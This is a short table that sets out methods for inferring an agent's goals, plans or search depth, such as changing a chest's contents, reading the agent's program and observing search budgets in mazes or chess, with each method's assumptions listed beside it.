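| Method | What the observer infers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chest and handing over the key | Which of three agents it is facing | The agent is one of the three and believes the chest is full |
| Reading the agent's program or brain | Goals | The observer knows what the internal parts stand for and which of them express the agent's own goals |
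| Partial plans | The goal and the current plan | A list of possible goals, randomised A*, a known distance estimate and a known range of budgets |
| Search budgets in mazes | Rewards and search depth | A search that can stop at any depth, with an evaluation function of a known form |
| Search budgets in chess | The amount of search | Every player wants to win and uses Monte Carlo tree search |
| Choosing the most revealing tree | Search depth and memory | Known payoffs, a fixed number of steps ahead and a memory that keeps only the latest payoffs |
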